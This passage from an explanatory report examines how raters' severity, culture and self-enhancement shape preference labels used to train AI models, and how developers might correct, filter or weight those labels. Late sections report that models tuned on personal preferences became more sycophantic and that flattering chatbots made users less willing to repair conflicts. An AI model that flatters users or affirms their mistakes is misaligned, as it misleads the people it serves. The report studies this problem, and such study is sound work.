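The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives answer $n$ the score $k$ on criterion $i$ rather than the next score down. Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ is how reluctant that rater is to take this step up the scale. Thresholds can capture extreme responding and midpoint use, which severity alone would not.

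Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion and threshold are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of "good" over "fair" are 1.5, so 82% of the ratings that are either "good" or "fair" will be "good". For a severe rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0, so the share falls to 50%. The model uses many such ratings to estimate the qualities and severities that best explain them.

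Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. This could have changed a developer's choice of model, but the evidence for the new ranking is weak. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also had to fit the statistical model to each source separately, and separate fits may not share a common zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

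Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviews of 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed in severity by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the average scores stopped rising, although scores adjusted for severity improved by 0.53 standard deviations over five months. If two individuals can differ that much, a comparison between countries with five raters each may reveal little about either country.

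Zhang and Esposito note that the adjustment works only if the project assigns work within a batch without regard to difficulty, each rater's severity stays constant, and shared work connects all the raters. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent. Their extension allows consistency to differ between raters. It also lets a rater's severity depend on the answer they have just judged and change gradually as they learn or tire. This is more realistic, but it requires more data and a record of the order in which each person worked.

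The fitted thresholds provide another check, because each higher score on a rating scale should require a better answer. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate hate speech and found that the thresholds for some questions were out of order, even for a question about violence on which the models agreed well (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). High agreement between raters therefore does not prove that they can distinguish the options on a scale.

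Severity in this model applies equally to every answer, so it corresponds to the offset and not to a preference for affirmation. To detect that preference, the auditor has to add a term that lets the difference between scores for affirming and correcting answers vary by country. Sachdeva and Boudol use a similar term to test whether AI raters judge comments about some identity groups more harshly than others. If the extra term is larger in Canada than in Japan, Canadian raters favor affirming answers more than Japanese raters do, but this doesn't show why.

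### Testing whether self-enhancement explains the difference

The test that would settle the matter is a regression on raters' choices. The auditor takes pairs in which one answer affirms a user's mistake and the other corrects it, and models the probability $P$ that rater $r$ in country $c$ chooses the affirming answer in pair $p$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_p + b_c + w\,z_r.$$

The term $a_p$ accounts for some affirming answers being more attractive than others, and $b_c$ is the country's general leaning. The rater's readiness to claim knowledge, $z_r$, is the bias score from a foil test. The auditor fits the model first without $z_r$, to find the gap between countries, and then with it. Because $b_c$ absorbs all average differences between countries, the slope $w$ depends only on comparisons between raters in the same country.

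Comparing raters within each country is essential. If Americans overclaim more than Japanese raters and also choose affirmation more often, the two differences may be unrelated, since the countries differ in many other ways. Self-enhancement becomes a credible explanation if, within each country, the raters who overclaim most also choose affirmation most.

Suppose American raters choose the affirming answer 60% of the time and Japanese raters 52%. In log-odds, these are 0.41 and 0.08, a gap of about 0.33. If the American average for $z_r$ is half a standard deviation higher and $w$ is 0.2, self-enhancement explains $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ of the gap, or roughly 30%. The rest must come from something else, such as politeness norms or instructions. If $w$ is zero, self-enhancement as measured by the foil test explains none of the gap, even if the countries differ greatly in overclaiming.

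A second regression should use pairs of equally accurate answers in which one sounds more confident. Its results could differ from the first because self-effacing raters may be more likely to defer to a confident answer. If an auditor combined the two kinds of pair, opposite effects could cancel out and go undetected.

A short foil test is noisy, and noise makes the slope look smaller than it is. If only half of the variation in test scores within each country reflects lasting differences between people, a true slope of 0.2 will appear as about 0.1. Translation is a second problem, because an invented term that sounds more plausible in Japanese than in English would distort the average difference between the countries, and with it the share of the gap that self-enhancement seems to explain. It would distort the slope much less, because everyone in a country sees the same version, so the slope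 is the more trustworthy result.

The auditor should include age, education and expertise in the model because they could influence both foil scores and labels. The model should also include raters' concern for harmony, which is the main rival explanation. Even with these controls, the regression can't prove that self-enhancement causes raters to choose affirming answers. An experiment that varied praise and agreement separately would provide stronger evidence, but the regression needs only labels that the project is already paying for.

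Smaller effects require more raters to detect. If each person judges 40 suitable pairs, and people's underlying tendency to choose affirmation varies by about 10 percentage points, roughly 50 raters per country would give an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.2. Detecting a slope of 0.05 with the same probability would take about 800 per country.

Nobody appears to have published this test for self-enhancement, but researchers have used the same approach for moral values. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* found that how much people cared about preventing harm to others and about purity partly explained why ratings of offensive language differed between regions. Differences between individuals mattered more than differences between national averages. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI also predicted labels. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors but also changed more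 answers that were already right. Self-reported traits can evidently predict labels, so the test for self-enhancement is worth running.

### What each correction removes

Standardising, severity adjustment and filtering solve different problems, and none of them specifically removes a liking for affirmation.

| Correction | Removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising each rater's scores | Differences in average score and spread | Erases real differences in approval |
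| Severity adjustment | General harshness on shared answers | May treat a justified standard as a habit |
| Filtering | Raters who fail a check | Changes the mix of people and countries |

Standardising each group's scores is the easiest correction to apply, but it is also the easiest to misuse because it can erase real differences in quality. Suppose Canadian raters give three English answers about heat pumps 9, 8 and 7, while Japanese raters give three Japanese answers 6, 5 and 4. The Japanese answers really are worse, because they recommend products that nobody sells in Japan. Standardising turns both sets of scores into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This removes the 3-point gap, which was the developer's evidence that the model serves Japanese users badly.

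Standardising each rater's scores can also erase how strongly a rater disapproves. Suppose one rater gives four answers 9, 9, 9 and 8, and another gives them 9, 9, 9 and 1 because the last contains dangerous advice. The last answer's standardised score is −1.73 in both cases.

Severity adjustment can keep some of a real difference between countries if their raters score enough of the same material. In the heat-pump example, suppose raters in both countries also score the same ten answers in translation, and the Japanese scores are 1 point lower on average. The model attributes 1 point to severity and leaves a gap of 2 points. This adjustment is right if the shared answers are equally good in both languages. If the Japanese versions are worse because of translation, the Japanese raters were accurate, and the adjustment removes a real difference, as standardising does.

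The same ambiguity arises when groups disagree about safety. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, applied a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 ratings of AI conversations. Asian raters detected safety problems at a rate of 39.1%, compared with 28.7% for White raters. An adjustment could make the two groups' rates match, but the rates don't show whether Asian raters were too strict or White raters missed real problems. Conversations with independently established faults would help to decide.

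Neither method changes pairwise choices much. A rater's general severity affects both scores equally, so it already cancels, and adjusting both scores by the same constant doesn't remove a rater's preference for affirming answers. To remove that preference, a developer has to decide that affirmation deserved no extra credit, which is a judgment about what makes an answer good and can't be derived from a statistical model.

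Filtering most visibly changes who remains in the rater pool. Suppose a project has 500 raters in each of two countries, and a consistency check removes 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, many of whom were working in a second language. The second country's share of the raters falls from 50% to 40%. In PluriHarms, where the less consistent raters were also more permissive, a similar check would make the ratings stricter as well as less noisy.

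Even attention checks can depend on opinion. Davani and colleagues excluded people who found any of five test comments offensive. The researchers all considered one of these, "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on.", harmless, but a careful reader might find it dismissive. They also excluded people who gave similar answers to every item. This screens out careless raters but may also screen out people who habitually choose the midpoint.

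Ghafouri and colleagues describe both deleting doubtful labels and giving them less weight, which is gentler. They say nobody yet knows whether either improves the reward model. A developer can test this on a particular dataset by training one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, then comparing how each scores affirming and correcting answers to the same prompts. If the scores barely differ, the correction has reduced some raters' influence for little benefit. If they differ a great deal, the developer should ask raters from each country to help examine the answers that the models score differently before choosing a model.

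## Deciding whose judgments count

A developer who has found a difference between Canadian and Japanese raters still has to decide how much each group should influence the model. Recruitment partly decides this in advance, because no later adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never joined the pool.

### The people behind the public datasets

PRISM is one of the best-documented collections of preferences from many countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to AI models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and to score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They linked every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can check which answers each person preferred.

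Although the participants came from many countries, 42% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 48% lived there. This was partly deliberate, because census-matched samples were available only in those two countries. But Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, also had few people to offer elsewhere. Of about 100,000 members who spoke fluent English and lived in the country of their birth, roughly 70,000 were American or British. All 6,584 of those in Africa lived in South Africa, and only 32 lived in Asia outside Israel.

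Community Alignment covers fewer countries in more depth, with 233,319 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also describes a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, who chose between answers that reflected different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 AI models answered the same everyday requests in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

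Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so choosing different raters can't make up for a lack of variety in those answers. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Similarly, if all the answers sound equally confident, the data won't show a preference for modesty even if raters have one.

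*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the existing Integrated Values Survey instead of recruiting raters. Interviewers for the survey questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries about topics such as family, work and religion. AI models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply the person would supposedly like and one they would not. The first release covers 100 people from each of 20 countries and contains about 500,000 of these comparisons.

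This method reaches people who would never join a labelling platform. It also keeps a rater's confidence in their own judgment from affecting a label, because the respondents never saw the AI answers. But people may present themselves favourably or modestly to an interviewer too, and the model-written comparisons rely on guesses about how a view about family life would carry over to a preference between two chatbot replies.

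### Where companies recruit

Commercial pools are harder to describe. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, identified at least 30 firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Twenty are headquartered in the United States, but many recruit worldwide. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they used.

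The available reports mention many of the same regions. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes a workforce concentrated in the Global South and examines conditions in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Is African Intelligence* that Kenyans still do low-paid AI training work. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) covers Egyptians who find small tasks on platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. However, data work also includes labelling images for self-driving cars and moderating violent content, so the countries where people do it are only a rough guide to where preference labels come from.

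AI training also has a better-paid tier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who now train AI systems. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings, of which 96% were remote but only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. Most employers on that site evidently care where their workers live, even for remote jobs.

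*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a clearer view of a commercial rater pool. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia built this preference dataset with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and a company called Translated managed those for 13 languages other than English. Chinese, Korean and Japanese make up almost half of the multilingual part but less than a tenth of the whole dataset.

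Scale AI's raters also most often called one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual requests were easier and produced more similar answers. An auditor might mistake either effect for a cultural difference in confidence, so preference data should record which company supplied each rater as well as the rater's country.

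These countries overlap only partly with the ones psychologists have studied. Research on self-enhancement is strongest for North America, Japan and China, so it is most useful for understanding the American professionals and East Asian language specialists in these pools. It provides almost no evidence about raters in Kenya, Egypt or the Philippines. Pools can also change quickly. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024 and cut ties with Scale AI in 2025, after Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale. Changing suppliers can unintentionally change the mix of countries, and therefore the model.

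### How much human preferences still matter

Developers now have several alternatives to asking people which answer they prefer. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code. Another AI model can compare two answers, and developers can give it written principles to judge by. Developers don't publish how they combine these methods with human judgments, so the evidence on how much human preferences still matter is indirect.

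Human preferences still had a role in AI training in 2025. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic said that data workers selected preferred outputs for training both Claude 3 and Claude 4. Wang and colleagues point out that developers who use automatic checks for mathematics and programming still stress that they need human feedback on tasks such as writing an engaging story. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest AI models. The thousands of openings in December 2026 suggest that demand for human work continues, though many of those jobs involve writing test problems or attacking models to find weaknesses.

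Automatic checks have probably reduced the influence of overconfident raters on questions with a definite answer. Human raters now mostly judge advice, tone and style, where their view of themselves may matter more and there is no answer key to show when they are overconfident.

Using AI judges doesn't remove the problem either, since they learned partly from human writing and human labels. They can also add their own bias. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own answers, which AI researchers also call "self-enhancement bias". A written principle such as "do not flatter the user" replaces the raters' idea of flattery with its writer's idea and the model's interpretation of it.

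AI models have so far been poor substitutes for particular people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries and had each talk to four AI models. GPT-4o then used the same conversations and each person's profile to predict that person's ranking. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own scores identified their favourite 69% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a simulated Kenyan rater's choices are not evidence of what Kenyans prefer until someone has compared them with the choices of real Kenyans.

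### One rater, one vote

The case for giving every rater the same influence is strong because nobody has to decide that one person's opinion is worth less than another's, and the rule doesn't depend on a disputed test of skill or personality. Anyone with the data can also check whether the developer followed the rule.

Few projects follow it, because they count labels rather than people. The PRISM researchers compared their participants with those of earlier projects, including the raters for one of Anthropic's first assistants. The demographic data on the raters who supplied more than 80% of that assistant's feedback covered only 28 people, all in the United States.

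Filtering can also discard some raters' judgments. In HelpSteer3, three to five people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If three Canadians call answer A "better" and two Japanese raters call B "slightly better", the filter discards both Japanese judgments. Such a filter removes careless labels, but it can also remove sincere minority views.

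Even when every rater's vote counts equally, the result can serve a minority badly. Kirk and colleagues had groups of 100 American PRISM participants choose the AI model with the highest average score, then checked how much other Americans liked that model. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups chose models that the population as a whole liked slightly more but non-white participants liked less.

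### Weighting by population

A model used all over the world should arguably reflect its users, not the membership of a recruitment platform. Survey researchers often make samples more representative by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. This works well when a group is somewhat under-represented, but it fails for PRISM's Indian raters.

Nine of the 1,500 participants were born in India, which is 0.6% of the sample. India has about 18% of the world's population. To bring the nine up to that share, each would need a weight of

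$$\frac{18\%}{0.6\%} = 30.$$

American-born raters make up 22.5% of the sample, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so each of these raters would count for less than a fifth of a vote. One Indian-born rater would then have more than 150 times the influence of one American-born rater.

The result would depend heavily on nine people's moods and habits. If one of them changed their mind about a pair of answers, the worldwide result would move by 2 percentage points. If six of the nine preferred an answer that affirms the user, the true share among people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%, and weighting would not narrow that range.

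Weighting also makes the whole sample less informative. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

Giving the nine Indian-born raters a weight of 30 and everyone else a weight of 0.82 would correct this one country's share, but it would cut the sample's effective size by more than four-fifths, to about 247.

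Worse, all nine participants born in India had moved abroad. They spoke fluent English and took online studies. Other research has found that emigrants often describe themselves differently from people in their home country, so the weights might amplify opinions that are unrepresentative of people living in India. Weighting also can't help with a country that had no participants, such as Egypt, because there are no responses to weight.

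Recruiting more people is the only real remedy. With 300 raters in India, a preference shared by 67% of the sample would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The raters would still need to vary in language, education and region, because a sample of urban English speakers would give a precise estimate of only that group's views.

### Weighting by skill

On questions of fact, some judgments deserve more weight than others. A heating engineer who notices that a calculation leaves out the roof should not be outvoted by three people who missed it. If a project measures raters' accuracy instead of asking them how accurate they are, influence shifts from overconfident novices to modest experts, whatever country they live in.

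A rater's skill can include knowledge of a culture. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, had native speakers score AI answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Training on these scores improved models more than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large. For example, the average score of Google's Gemma 2 model on a ten-point scale rose from 6.49 to 6.89 for Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.84 for Arabic ones.

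Guo and colleagues' main panel consisted of two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people. They checked the panel's scores against those of additional native speakers, including only one for Arabic, and found strong agreement. They trained on the best- and worst-scored answers to each question, which doesn't remove the effect of a rater's personal liking for confident or flattering answers. With only two people representing the Arab world, such a liking could easily be mistaken for a cultural norm.

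Skill can justify extra votes only up to a point. Knowing how heat pumps work makes a rater better at judging whether an answer about them is right, but gives the rater no special authority over how warmly a chatbot should speak to somebody else.

### Separate models for countries and individuals

If people want different things, a developer could offer separate models instead of looking for a compromise. In PRISM, even the most popular AI model was American participants' first choice at most 45% of the time when it was shown with three others. Separate models would let users in one country get blunt answers and users in another get gentle ones, without either group outvoting the other.

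PLURAL provides the most detailed evidence on models for whole countries. Agarwal and colleagues tuned copies of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the values in each copy's answers with the country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies. Tuning narrowed the gap by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three in between. Simply telling the model where the user lived narrowed the gap by at most 6.3%.

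Human evaluators in India, Japan and Brazil saw pairs of answers and picked the one more typical of values in their country. They chose the tuned model over the original with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result for Brazil could be chance. The researchers had picked the requests on which the two models differed most, so the advantage in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Evaluators may also sometimes have preferred the answer they judged less typical, since they were not asked which one they liked.

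Other work also suggests this. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one model for each country in Community Alignment, adding AI-written explanations of why a rater might have made each choice. On average, the models matched people's survey answers 8.59% better than the best alternative. This again measures how closely a model resembles a population, not how useful it is to that population's members.

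The tuned models also differed from each other much less than the countries do. PLURAL's models retained only about 18% of the variation between countries, although a different training method raised this to 30%. Even a model that matched its country perfectly would fit many users badly, because preferences vary so much within countries. Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating every user as if they held their country's average values risks stereotyping them.

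Giving each person their own model avoids that risk, but the gain so far is small. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama model, the same model with a description of the user in its instructions, a version trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one that also learned each participant's own preferences. The participants didn't know which was which.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model, out of 100 |
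|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. Learning the individual's preferences added about 1.5 points. Describing the user made the results worse, mainly because it shortened the answers, and participants liked long ones.

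The two trained models were also more sycophantic than the others, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend. Participants favored both traits, and this held after the researchers controlled for length. For a self-enhancing user, a personal model may therefore be the most efficient way to supply flattery. Whether that counts as success depends on what a preference for flattery represents.

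### A mistake or a preference

In the earlier example, a user has miscalculated a house's heat loss. A rater who thinks highly of their own arithmetic picks the answer that confirms the user's result. The developer has to decide whether to correct that label or respect it.

The argument for correcting labels for self-enhancement is that self-enhancement is by definition unwarranted, so a label that depends on it depends on a false belief. A model trained on such labels would learn to repeat the raters' mistakes to people who ask it for help.

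The opposing argument is that raters can hold false beliefs about themselves and still have real preferences. Someone who overrates their arithmetic can still sincerely enjoy encouragement, and people can enjoy a compliment they know is insincere. The developer asked raters which answer they preferred, so overruling them because their personality scores are too high would be paternalistic. If those scores differ by country, the developer would also be discounting some nations' tastes more than others'.

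Each argument is right about a different kind of label. If the rater chose the affirming answer because they thought the calculation was correct, they made a mistake by their own standard, and correcting the label gives them the right answer they wanted. PRISM's survey suggests that most people would accept this. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

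Now suppose both answers point out the missing roof, but one also praises the user's effort. Neither answer is wrong, so a rater who prefers the one with praise is expressing a taste. Every taste has causes, so explaining this one by self-enhancement, upbringing or mood is no reason to discard it.

A project can partly separate mistakes from real preferences for affirmation by showing raters the relevant facts after they choose and letting them choose again. Raters who switch had made a mistake, while those who don't may really prefer affirmation or may be too sure of themselves to believe the correction.

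The hard cases arise when an informed person still wants to hear something untrue or harmful. Kirk and colleagues argue that people's preferences may conflict with their own long-term interests or with the interests of others, and ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. Flattery in personal conflicts raises both problems. In the experiments on chatbots that took the user's side, people rated the affirming answers highly but became less willing to repair the relationship, and the other person in the conflict did not rate the answers.

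Values produce similar conflicts. If a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains comparisons that favor that view, because its creators chose to record values without judging them. A developer who respected every local preference would have to train a model to argue for that view. Refusing is a moral decision, and the developer should describe it as one instead of as the removal of rater bias.

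### Is there a neutral amount of modesty?

Correcting for self-enhancement seems to require a neutral baseline, and critics can fairly object that any baseline is some culture's norm. If a developer adjusts Canadian labels until they resemble Japanese ones, Japanese manners become the standard. Adjusting both towards the average favours whichever country supplied more raters. Even an answer with no praise isn't neutral, since some readers will find it businesslike and others cold.

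The objection is convincing for tone but weaker for confidence, because confidence can be checked against accuracy. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 should be right, wherever the raters live. If only 600 are right, the model is overconfident, even if it sounds natural to local readers.

Culture matters again when the model puts that 80% into words. "Probably" may sound weaker in one language than its nearest equivalent does in another. People may also disagree about whether an expert should volunteer doubts or give firm advice and take responsibility for it. Checking the numbers can't settle that disagreement, and putting accuracy before politeness is itself a value judgment. PRISM's participants widely supported that priority, but they were English speakers who had signed up for online research.

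A developer therefore has good reason to keep the facts and the degree of certainty the same in every country while letting local raters decide how to express them. Users everywhere should learn that the heat-loss calculation omits the roof. People in each country should decide whether the answer opens with that fact, with thanks or with a compliment, and individual users should be able to change that choice.

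The rating form can separate judgments of accuracy from personal preferences by asking two questions, "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which would you rather receive?" Specialists whose accuracy the project has measured should answer the first, because people tend to see answers that flatter them as objective. The project should recruit the people who will use the model to answer the second, and count their answers equally.
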